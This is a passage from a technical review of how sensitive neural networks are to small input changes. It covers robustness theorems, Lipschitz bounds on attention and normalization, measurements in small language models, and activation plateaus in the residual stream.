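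*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents an argument of this kind but cautions that it doesn't prove robustness impossible for real images, which may lie near a structured, lower-dimensional surface. Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) show that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rises. The paper doesn't determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

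*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the dimension of its "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a given class. The paper reports that this dimension correlates with robustness and that other training methods can lower it. If that is right, vulnerability depends on more than the number of pixels, which training can't change.

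### A theorem about networks of fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that for some tasks stable and accurate networks exist but standard training cannot find them. The task is to label points in a cube of two or more dimensions with 0 or 1. The designer fixes the number of layers and neurons of a ReLU network in advance. If the training and validation sets together are large enough for that architecture, then with high probability:

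- Some network with that architecture labels every training and validation point correctly and minimizes the training loss.
- Every network with that architecture, whatever the training method, gives wrong answers within a distance ε of many of the data points. One perturbation, which changes at most two coordinates, works for all of these points. Bastounis and colleagues can make ε as small as they like by choosing a suitable data distribution.
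- A ReLU network with a different architecture labels all the points correctly and stays correct in a small ball around each of them.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the instability comes from. In it, 1,000 points lie along a line, with correct labels that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and depend only on position along the line. Each point with label 1 is also shifted off the line by a tiny distance δ, in a second coordinate. A network with one neuron per layer can label every point correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ. But moving a label-1 point by δ, back onto the line, changes the network's output to 0 even though the correct label is still 1.

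A stable network must reproduce the alternating labels along the line itself. With one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, the output along the line has at most 11 straight pieces, and each piece can cross the decision threshold only once. The network therefore gives a single label on each of at most 12 stretches of the line, and that label is wrong for about half the positions in each stretch. At least 494 of the 1,000 positions get the wrong label. Every data point is on the line or within δ of it, so each of these errors is within δ of a data point. A network with about two neurons per point could reproduce the labels.

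Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed architecture can cure instability in general, and that adding data can make it worse. They prove this for tasks whose labels alternate faster and faster towards one end of a line, but photographs and text may not resemble those tasks. The part about the shortcut probably applies better to real data, which may well contain faint features that correlate with the label.

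The sample also has to be enormous compared with the network. With hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons, it must exceed a constant times

[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) …]^(3/2)

For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this requirement is about a billion points even if the constant is 1, and the proof uses a larger constant. Each further layer of 100 neurons multiplies the requirement by about 1,000, so no dataset is large enough for a network with dozens of such layers. The third part of the theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because the radius within which the other network is guaranteed to be stable shrinks with the fourth power of the sample size. For 1,000 training points, the radius is below a trillionth of the cube's side.

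Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct tasks for which a stable network and an unstable one have the same architecture, make no errors on the data, and have weights as close together as we like. For example, take two data points, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and a system that answers 1 when β(x − t) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, with β > 0. If t = 1, both answers are right, but the slightest move to the left from x = 1 flips the second. If t = ½, both points can move by almost ½ without changing the answer. The two systems' weights differ only in the constant term, which is −β in the first and −β/2 in the second. Shrinking β brings the weights closer together and makes the slope gentler, but the first system stays just as unstable.

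These two systems make the same number of errors, and capping the weights or the Lipschitz constant doesn't exclude the unstable one. They differ in margin, which is zero for the first system at x = 1. The losses in the theorem depend only on the final 0 or 1. Cross-entropy on the underlying score would favour t = ½ here, so the result applies less directly to ordinary training.

### The law of robustness

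In the example with 1,000 points, a network needed more neurons to be stable than to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove something similar for a much wider range of data and models. Suppose we have n training points in d dimensions, and each label is a true value plus random noise. Even a perfect model of the true values would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of the noise. A model with a clearly lower training error must have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness is that, with high probability, any such model with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

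√(nd/p)

For example, MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each. With one parameter per image (p = n), the expression equals 28. With a million parameters it falls to 6.9, and it reaches 1 only at p = nd, which is about 47 million. Classically, n parameters are enough to fit n numbers, but fitting them smoothly takes d times as many.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which have a large effect. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with an explicit factor of at most 1/512, which reduces the 28 to less than 0.06, before the logarithm reduces it further. This is far below the slope of about 1.4 needed to fit labels of 1 and −1 at typical points on a unit sphere, which are about 1.4 apart. For a dataset like MNIST, the law predicts how the smallest possible Lipschitz constant scales with size but gives almost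 no information about its actual value.

The proof has two steps. The first concerns a single function f, fixed before anyone draws the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which here means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the data:

P(|f(x) − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant that depends on the distribution.

Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. To fit the labels, f must be near 1 at about half of the points and near −1 at the rest. The average of f can't be close to both values, so for at least one of them, the chance that f is near that value at a random point is only about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n points is then about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

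The second step counts the functions that training could choose from. A model with p adjustable weights can represent infinitely many functions, but functions with nearly equal weights are nearly the same. It is enough to check a grid of weights, a method known as covering. With 1,000 grid values per weight, the grid has 1000^p points, or about exp(6.9p). The chance that any of these functions fits the data is at most their number times the chance for one:

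exp(6.9p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/(6.9p), which gives the law. The argument covers every function in the class at once, so the law holds however training picks one. Bubeck and Sellke note that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, is not a practical way to avoid the law.

Smooth fits exist near p = nd. For points spread over a sphere, we can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training point xᵢ and add the bumps. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and d grow. But smoothness shouldn't be the only goal, because this function memorizes the training labels and outputs roughly zero at a typical new point.

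### How far the assumptions reach

The law requires label noise, because a small, smooth model might fit clean labels perfectly. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. But the law applies only to models that fit this noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law.

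Choosing which dimension to use is harder. Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, but images fill only a small part of pixel space. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of the pixel count. For MNIST they consider values between 15 and 150, which makes nd about 1 to 10 million parameters. They make what they call a highly speculative comparison with experiments in which networks became robust on MNIST somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

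"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. This prediction assumes that the data have an effective dimension in the thousands. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images would give only 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. But such estimates may not suit the law, according to the paper, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone establishes the right dimension, the law can't explain why robust ImageNet classifiers have been hard to build.

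The covering step also needs bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without this bound for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations, though the result is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Each neuron in such a network folds the response surface along a flat crease. Creases in different places can't cancel, so a surface with Lipschitz constant L can't have a crease that changes the slope by more than 2L. A limit on L therefore limits the effective weights, however large the original weights are.

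Peter relaxes the assumption about the data, allowing distributions in which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry permits. The rate √(nd/p) still holds, but only while the parameter count p times a logarithmic factor stays below about 61n. Beyond that the proven bound is weaker, and Peter constructs data for which the original rate actually fails when the model is much larger still. For MNIST, where d = 784, p = nd is 784n, well past the limit.

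Wu, Huang and Zhang drop isoperimetry altogether and assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They get √(n/p), without the factor of √d. The choice of assumption changes the result for MNIST's 60,000 images a great deal:

| Parameters | Isoperimetry, d = 784: √(nd/p) | Isoperimetry, d = 15: √(nd/p) | Any bounded data: √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
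| 47 million | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that about n parameters may be enough to fit general data smoothly. Their bound allows this but doesn't establish it, because a weaker lower bound isn't evidence that small models can be smooth.

They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for a model of any size. It holds because if we put enough noisy points into a bounded region, some of them lie close together with different labels, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. For MNIST's 784 dimensions, the bound gives 1.01, which is no real constraint. If the same crowding occurred on a ten-dimensional surface, the bound would give 3, and adding parameters would not reduce it.

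### A law for classifiers that jump

The law of robustness bounds the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which changes when the scores are rescaled. *The Price of Robustness*, by von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), replaces this constant with "class stability", the input margin (distance to the decision boundary) averaged over the data. Class stability depends only on the classifier's decisions and is meaningful even for a classifier that jumps between classes and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

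They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the best error that any classifier in its class achieves on new data, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). This bound is the reciprocal of the earlier expression. For MNIST it is 1/28 at p = n, about 0.15 at p = 10⁶, and 1 at p = nd, again up to constants. The proof assumes isoperimetry and a finite collection of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Finiteness is a mild restriction in practice, since a network with w 16-bit weights belongs to a collection of 2^(16w), which gives p ≈ 11w.

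For infinite collections of classifiers, class stability isn't enough. If the score is w·tanh(x), the classifiers with w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 have almost equal weights and a single boundary point each, yet they disagree almost everywhere. So a grid of weights doesn't represent the classifiers between its points. Von Berg and colleagues therefore also require the scores to stay away from zero on average, and bound the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This is essentially the ratio that gives the guaranteed radius for a single input.

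They tested these ideas on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, from 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and, on MNIST, networks with neurons whose output jumps from one value to another. They kept only networks that reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data. To estimate class stability, they increased the size of an adversarial perturbation until the prediction changed, then averaged that size over the dataset.

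Class stability rose with width in all of these families, including the networks with jumping neurons. In the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, class stability and the normalized margin followed the same trend as test accuracy and eventually levelled off. The usual weight norms did not track test accuracy as closely.

The experiments agree with the law in direction but are a weak test of it. The law sets only an upper bound, so a network of any width could fall far below it, and the rise with width may have another cause. An attack can also miss the nearest point on the boundary, so the measured distances are probably too long. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so their decision boundaries may differ a lot from those of a good classifier.

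### Large networks can be smooth but need not be

Both laws limit what a small network can do, but neither implies that a large network will be smooth or stable. Size can't guarantee this, because a large network with its extra weights set to zero can compute the same function as any smaller one with the same number of layers, so it can be at least as steep. Whether a large network turns out smooth depends on which of the available fits training finds. In Khromov and Singh's measurements, the Lipschitz bounds fell with width once the networks had more capacity than they needed to fit the training data, which suggests that ordinary training often finds a smoother fit.

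Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which keep their first layer at random values and train only the last. In the setting they studied and by their measure of sensitivity, these models remain non-robust at every size. The neural tangent kernel, another simplified model of network training, does reach the smoothness that the law permits once p is about nd, if its activation function is suitable.

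A network that must be steep under the law of robustness may still be steep only in a small part of its input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared slope. A function made of very narrow bumps, for example, is flat almost everywhere and steep only next to the training points. The law therefore applies to worst-case sensitivity, and a network can satisfy it while hardly responding to a typical small change in its input.

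## What in a transformer amplifies a small change, and what damps it?

In a trained transformer, attention and the feed-forward network can amplify a small change, while normalization usually shrinks it. The residual stream carries the change from layer to layer. Its size at the last layer depends on the combined effect of dozens of these steps, which researchers first studied in simpler networks with random weights.

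### Order and chaos in random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and theory can predict what many layers will do to a small difference between two inputs. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews this theory, which Poole and colleagues developed in 2016 for very wide, fully connected networks. Each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference by about

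χ₁ = σ² · E[φ′(z)²]

where σ² sets the spread of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and E averages over the inputs z that neurons typically receive. Large weights stretch the difference, and flat parts of the activation function shrink it. If χ₁ is 0.9, a hundred layers reduce the length of the difference to about 0.5% of what it was. If χ₁ is 1.1, they make it 117 times as long.

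In this theory, networks with χ₁ below 1 are ordered and those with χ₁ above 1 are chaotic. Labatie (2019) explains in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* that both are hard to train when they are deep. In an ordered network, the later layers receive nearly the same signal for every input. In a chaotic one, a little input noise grows until it overwhelms the signal, and the training gradients become noise too. Very deep networks of this kind therefore train only near the critical point, χ₁ = 1. Farid notes that researchers have trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers using a related but stricter condition, in which every singular value of the Jacobian is close to 1.

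Residual connections make it much easier to balance amplification and damping. Labatie measures sensitivity by how much a network increases the ratio of noise to signal, so scaling up the output doesn't affect it. In networks without residual connections, the effects of successive layers multiply, and either this ratio explodes or the signal collapses. In residual networks with batch normalization, sensitivity grows only as a power of depth.

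A simplified calculation shows how residual connections and normalization can slow the growth of noise. Suppose each layer's output has a squared noise-to-signal ratio 1.5 times that of its input. A hundred plain layers multiply the ratio by 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Suppose instead that each layer adds its output to a running stream, and normalization keeps all these outputs the same size. If the outputs are unrelated to each other, the hundredth contributes only about 1% of the stream's squared length, so its extra noise adds little to the total. The stream's ratio then grows about 8-fold over the hundred layers.

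Transformers also add normalized contributions to a residual stream, though they normalize differently. But the theory only describes networks at initialization, and training changes the weights a great deal.

### Two ways attention responds

Recall that attention outputs a weighted average at each position i, yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Here vⱼ is the value vector computed from token j, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. *Chaos in reason* splits the response to a small change into two terms:

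δyᵢ = Σⱼ (δaᵢⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(δvⱼ)

The routing term, with δaᵢⱼ, comes from attention shifting between tokens. The mixing term, with δvⱼ, comes from changes in the values themselves.

Mixing averages the values, so one position's output never moves further than the value that moved most, and the averaging can damp a change. If attention is spread evenly over 100 values and each moves by a length r, their average moves by only about r/10 when the directions are unrelated, but by the full r when the directions are the same.

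The routing term has no such limit, which is why standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this with a token placed at zero. In an example with three one-number tokens, 0, 10 and −10, the attention score between two tokens is their product, and each token's value is the token itself. The token at 0 has a score of zero with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their mean, 0. Moving it to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two tokens to 0.1 and −0.1. It then attends more to the token at 10, and its output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input.

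The slope at zero in this example is ⅓ plus the variance of the three tokens. If the outer tokens are at 100 and −100, the slope is about 6,667, and spreading them further apart increases it without limit.

When a position gives all its attention to one token, a small change in the scores leaves the attention weights, and so the routing, almost unchanged. *Chaos in reason* checked whether this happens in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, by measuring how evenly each position spreads its attention. On a scale from 0 (all attention on one token) to 1 (a perfectly even spread), the model stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, so small changes in the scores could still shift its attention.

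### How the bound grows with the length of the text

In a real transformer, normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, so the slope is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a bound for the kind of attention that language models use, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For n tokens of length at most R, a single attention head has

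L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where V is the matrix that produces the values and A is the matrix that produces the attention scores. With the weights and R fixed, this bound grows like √n.

Mixing alone can amplify a change by a factor of order √n in a sequence of n tokens. Suppose every position gives all its attention to the first token, and V leaves vectors unchanged. If the first token moves by r, all n outputs move by r, so the change over the whole sequence has length √n·r. With 100 tokens, that is 10 times the original change. *Chaos in reason* states that mixing cannot amplify a perturbation beyond the norm of the value weights, but this holds only for each position separately. This matters because the next-token scores depend on the final output at the last position, and in this example attention moves that position by only r.

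The worst-case √n growth can occur. When V leaves vectors unchanged, Castin and colleagues construct inputs at which the local Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2, for all lengths n up to a limit that depends on A and R. With the values they measured in trained models, the limit is above 10⁸⁰ tokens.

On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers grew roughly like n^(1/4) in the language model BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 2 tokens to 100, the range tested, raises the constant by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for √n. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, because GPT-2's learned position information made the length of the token vectors depend on the number of tokens, so R was not fixed.

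### What normalization removes and the residual path keeps

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x of D numbers by their root mean square, S = ‖x‖/√D. (A learned scaling of each coordinate follows.) If x changes by a small δ, then S changes by S(x·δ)/‖x‖². Differentiating x/S therefore gives

δy = (1/S) · [δ − x(x·δ)/‖x‖²]

The subtracted term is the radial part of δ, which points along x. RMSNorm removes it because dividing a vector by its size cancels any change in its length. The rest of δ is divided by S. For x = (3, 4), S is about 3.54. A change of (0.03, 0.04) points along x, so it disappears. A change of (−0.04, 0.03) is perpendicular to x, so it shrinks from length 0.05 to 0.014.

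For most perturbations, dividing by S matters far more than removing the part along x. The residual stream of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so a random perturbation has on average only 1/1,536 of its squared length along x, and removing that part barely changes its length. Dividing by S damps a change only when S is greater than 1; if S were 0.1, it would magnify the change tenfold. In either case, the part perpendicular to x keeps the same size relative to the vector. The size of the change that enters attention or the feed-forward network therefore depends on how large the perturbation is relative to the stream.

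Most current transformers normalize only the input to each attention or feed-forward step, and the stream bypasses the normalization. If F stands for normalization followed by either step, the new stream is x + F(x), and a perturbation δ becomes δ + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of F. The radial part of δ does not enter the attention or feed-forward computation, but it stays in the stream. It can still have an effect later, because each later addition is smaller relative to a longer stream.

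The squared length of the new perturbation is

‖δ + Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δ·Jδ

so the direction of the response matters as well as its size. Suppose Jδ is half as long as δ. The perturbation in the stream grows by 50% if the two point the same way and by 12% if they are perpendicular. If they point in opposite directions, it shrinks by half.

Normalization has a stronger effect when it acts on the whole stream. Tomihari and Karakida (*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, 2025) studied models that apply the same attention layer repeatedly and normalize the result after each pass. They proved a bound on how much one pass can stretch a change. The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the shortest vector entering the normalization. They also trained such models to solve Sudoku and measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate.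 The exponent is positive if the trajectories move apart and negative if they converge.

Only models with an exponent close to zero reached high accuracy. The largest exponent in successful models was about 0.1, at which a small change grows roughly fivefold over the 16 passes used in training. Models constrained to settle down had negative exponents and did worse, so more damping isn't always better. These looped models had no feed-forward network or information about token positions, which limits the comparison with ordinary language models.

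### Measurements in a trained language model

*Chaos in reason* (July 2026) measured the Jacobians of the separate parts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The feed-forward network, or MLP, computes two sets of numbers from its input and multiplies them in pairs, with one set gating the other. A change in the input alters both sets, and where one number is large, a small change in its partner has a large effect. The spectral norm of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 in every layer. The average squared stretch of a random perturbation was also above 1, except in the first few layers. Both rose towards the end of the network. A formula using only the overall size of the weight matrices and the typical size of the activations predicted the average squared stretch well, so the expansion doesn't seem to depend on the fine arrangement of the weights.

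The attention Jacobian, taken over the whole sequence, also had a norm above 1 in every layer. The paper reports that this norm grew approximately like √n with the number of tokens n, but it gives no fitted exponent. That is faster than the n^(1/4) growth Castin and colleagues found in BERT and the random GPT-2. Both results can be right, because the rate depends on how many positions attend to the same tokens and on whether the token vectors change in length, and both can differ between models. Until someone fits the exponent on several current models, it is safer to treat √n as a worst case than as a description of ordinary text.

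These norms describe each part on its own, starting from its normalized input, so they don't show how much a perturbation in the stream grows. The paper measured that growth by adding small perturbations to one token and following them through all the layers. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers.

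The MLP's norms were therefore rising towards the end of the network, where the perturbations were shrinking. The formula for the residual path allows this because it divides the branch's response by S, which is large when the stream is long, and because a response that opposes the perturbation cancels part of it. The paper's interpretation is that the final layers contract as the model's next-token prediction settles. That is plausible, but the measurement doesn't test it.

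In the level middle part, the response was almost exactly proportional to the perturbation, growing as its size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. For very small perturbations, rounding error kept the response from shrinking further. Above that limit, the derivatives described the model well at the sizes tested. Larger perturbations may behave differently, for example if they stay on an activation plateau, where the model's later computation hardly changes.

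The paper reports qualitatively identical results for Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, for both the Jacobians and the layer-by-layer growth, but gives no numbers for that model.

### Steeper layers that line up less

Farid measured how training changes this growth in two small language models, the 6-layer Pythia-70M and the 12-layer Pythia-160M, whose developers published weights from many points in training. Farid computed the most that each layer, and then all the layers together, could stretch a perturbation to the residual stream, and averaged the results over eight 16-token prompts.

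The results are natural logarithms, so an increase of 1 multiplies the stretch by about 2.7. The alignment score is the logarithm of the whole network's stretch, divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' stretches. It equals 1 if the direction each layer stretches most leaves that layer pointing exactly along the direction the next layer stretches most. The last two rows of the table convert Farid's averages into approximate growth factors.

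| | 70M, before training | 70M, after | 160M, before training | 160M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log stretch per layer, beyond the stream's own growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Log stretch of the whole network, divided by the number of layers | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment score | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Stretch of the whole network | 190 | 800 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Product of the layers' stretches | 2,400 | 10⁸ | 30,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |

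Training made individual layers much steeper. In the 70M model, the typical layer's stretch relative to the residual stream, in the direction it stretched most, rose from about 2-fold to about 10-fold and was still rising at the end of training. The stretch of the whole network increased far less, and in the 70M model it settled within the first 3% of training.

As with the product bound for image classifiers, multiplying the layers' stretches overstates the total because their steepest directions don't line up. Suppose each of two layers stretches one direction tenfold and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. A perturbation that the first layer stretches tenfold grows 100-fold in total if it then points along the second layer's steep direction, about 51-fold if it is at 60 degrees to that direction, and only 10-fold if it is at a right angle. The product of the two norms is 100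 in every case. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so most of the possible growth doesn't occur without some alignment.

Even the 800-fold stretch of the worst perturbation in the trained 70M model mostly reflects growth of the residual stream. Farid's averages imply that the stream became roughly 100 times as long between the first layer and the last, so the perturbation grew perhaps five to ten times relative to the stream. This relative size matters because the next normalization rescales the stream and the perturbation together.

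These results come from two small models and very short texts, and larger models may not follow the same pattern. But they show that the worst-case stretch depends heavily on alignment between layers. If the layers of the trained 160M model lined up perfectly and their norms stayed the same, its worst-case stretch would rise from about 1,000 to about 5 × 10¹³. The *MSign* paper found that alignment between neighbouring layers increased in training runs that became unstable.

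## Is the surface jagged or flat, and can explanations rely on it?

A response surface can be jagged at a fine scale and nearly flat at a coarser one. The surface of a ReLU network consists of an enormous number of flat pieces that meet at creases, but neighbouring pieces often have almost the same slope. In a language model, a large change to a hidden activation can leave the output almost the same until the activation reaches a border, where the output changes quickly. This affects explanations of a model's behaviour, because many methods measure the slope at one point, or change an activation and observe the output.

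### How many flat pieces a network has

A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off, because the D matrices in its Jacobian, W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, change only when a neuron switches. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and three such lines generally cut the plane into seven linear regions. In deeper networks, the switching lines of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones.

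Depth can multiply the number of linear regions. The function 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½) uses two neurons. As x goes from 0 to 1, it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Feeding its output into a second copy gives four pieces, and a chain of ten copies gives 1,024 pieces, with slopes of ±1,024, using only 20 neurons.

Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than this. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The average distance from a point to the nearest border shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they counted the regions on planes through the input space of networks learning MNIST. A network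 with N neurons started with about N²/2 regions. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The number changed little during training, and usually stayed similar even when the labels were random. To create many more regions, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly along a path. That requires large slopes or very precise coordination between them, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are difficult to learn with gradient-based training.

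Near the training data, the number of linear regions can fall late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which this drop coincided with a rise in adversarial robustness. To explain this, Patel and Montúfar define local complexity as the average density of creases around the data after a little random noise is added to every neuron's threshold. They prove an upper bound, in terms of local complexity, on how much the output varies over the data. The bound must also depend on something other than creases, because the output of a steep linear function varies a lot even though it has no creases.

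A low count of linear regions can also be a bad sign. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), researchers deliberately made a network collapse, so that it gave nearly the same features for every input. After 150 training steps, the network kept only about 5% of its initial regions.

### Why many pieces need not mean a rough surface

The number of straight pieces in a function is a poor measure of its roughness. A thousand pieces can follow the curve x² between 0 and 1 with the slope changing by only 0.002 where two pieces meet. A function with two pieces can go from a slope of 1,000 to −1,000.

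*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) argues that trained networks with the same number of linear regions can differ in how nonlinear they are, because the slope and size of each region also matter. The density of regions also keeps growing with model size. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had similar linear functions. A path through the input space of such a network crosses many region boundaries, but the output along it can still look like a smooth curve.

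### Plateaus in the residual stream

Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so they have no exact linear regions. The closest equivalent of a ReLU switching is a sign change in a feed-forward gate. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the scale of these switches with the scale at which the output changes.

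In one experiment, researchers ran a model on two prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer as vectors A and B. Then they reran the first prompt with A replaced by a blend, A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each blend, they measured how far the final layer's output had moved from its original value.

With two prompts that differed only in the last word, "very" in one and "in" in the other, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. With prompts ending in "mist" and "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", while similar ones often share a region. Each curve shows the change as a fraction of the total for that pair, so a straight line doesn't imply that the output changed a lot.

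They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. The curves became steeper in the middle during training and were steeper in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested. Either the models develop more regions or the existing borders become sharper. Two-dimensional slices through the residual stream clearly showed borders sharpening, and a few showed possible signs of regions splitting.

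In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the final layer's 4,864 gates changed sign between A and B, but the output usually crossed only one border. A stable region therefore seems much larger than a linear region, although nobody has measured its size directly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found the same pattern around single activations. They rotated an activation towards random directions while keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them. A rotation of 40° moves the activation by 2 sin 20°, or 68% of its length, so the plateau extends far beyond tiny perturbations. Changing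 a word can still change the output, because it can move the activation into another region, as in the example with "very" and "in".

### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, blended pairs of activations in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result at every later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making them a little flatter and the border between them a little sharper. They remained when the researchers held the attention outputs at their average over the blend, but disappeared when the outputs of the feed-forward networks (MLPs) were held constant in the same way. A version of the model without normalization had almost identical plateaus.

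A toy calculation shows how small effects compound across layers. Suppose each layer applies the function 3t² − 2t³ to a number t between 0 and 1. This leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other value towards 0 or 1. Five layers turn 0.4 into 0.03 and 0.6 into 0.97. Each layer multiplies the slope at ½ by 1.5, so the slope there is 7.6 after five layers and about 58 after ten. The surface becomes almost flat near 0 and 1, so it has to be steep in between, because the output still rises from 0 to 1.

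Consistent with this, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Jacobians of the MLPs were largest at the border, where neurons also switched more densely. Averaging the slope over all activations would therefore hide both the flat regions and the steep borders.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found similar borders in three recent models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin and measured how quickly the output of a few layers changed. The output changed slowly near real activations and faster somewhere between two of them. This rise in speed, or barrier, was usually absent between pairs of artificial activations with the same average and correlations as real ones. In random comparisons of a real pair with an artificial pair, the real pair had the higher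 barrier at least 94% of the time.

Artificial activations also tended to shrink as they passed through a layer, while real ones usually grew. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves unusual activations towards regions the model normally uses. The growth rates support this only indirectly, since an activation can grow at the normal rate and still be unusual in other ways.

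### Does the model respond more to meaningful directions?

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a concept, such as gender or tense, with its own direction. These directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature interferes slightly with the others. A model that computes with such features has to suppress the interference while still responding to real features. It should therefore respond more to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to an equally large perturbation spread over two.

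Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation a by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

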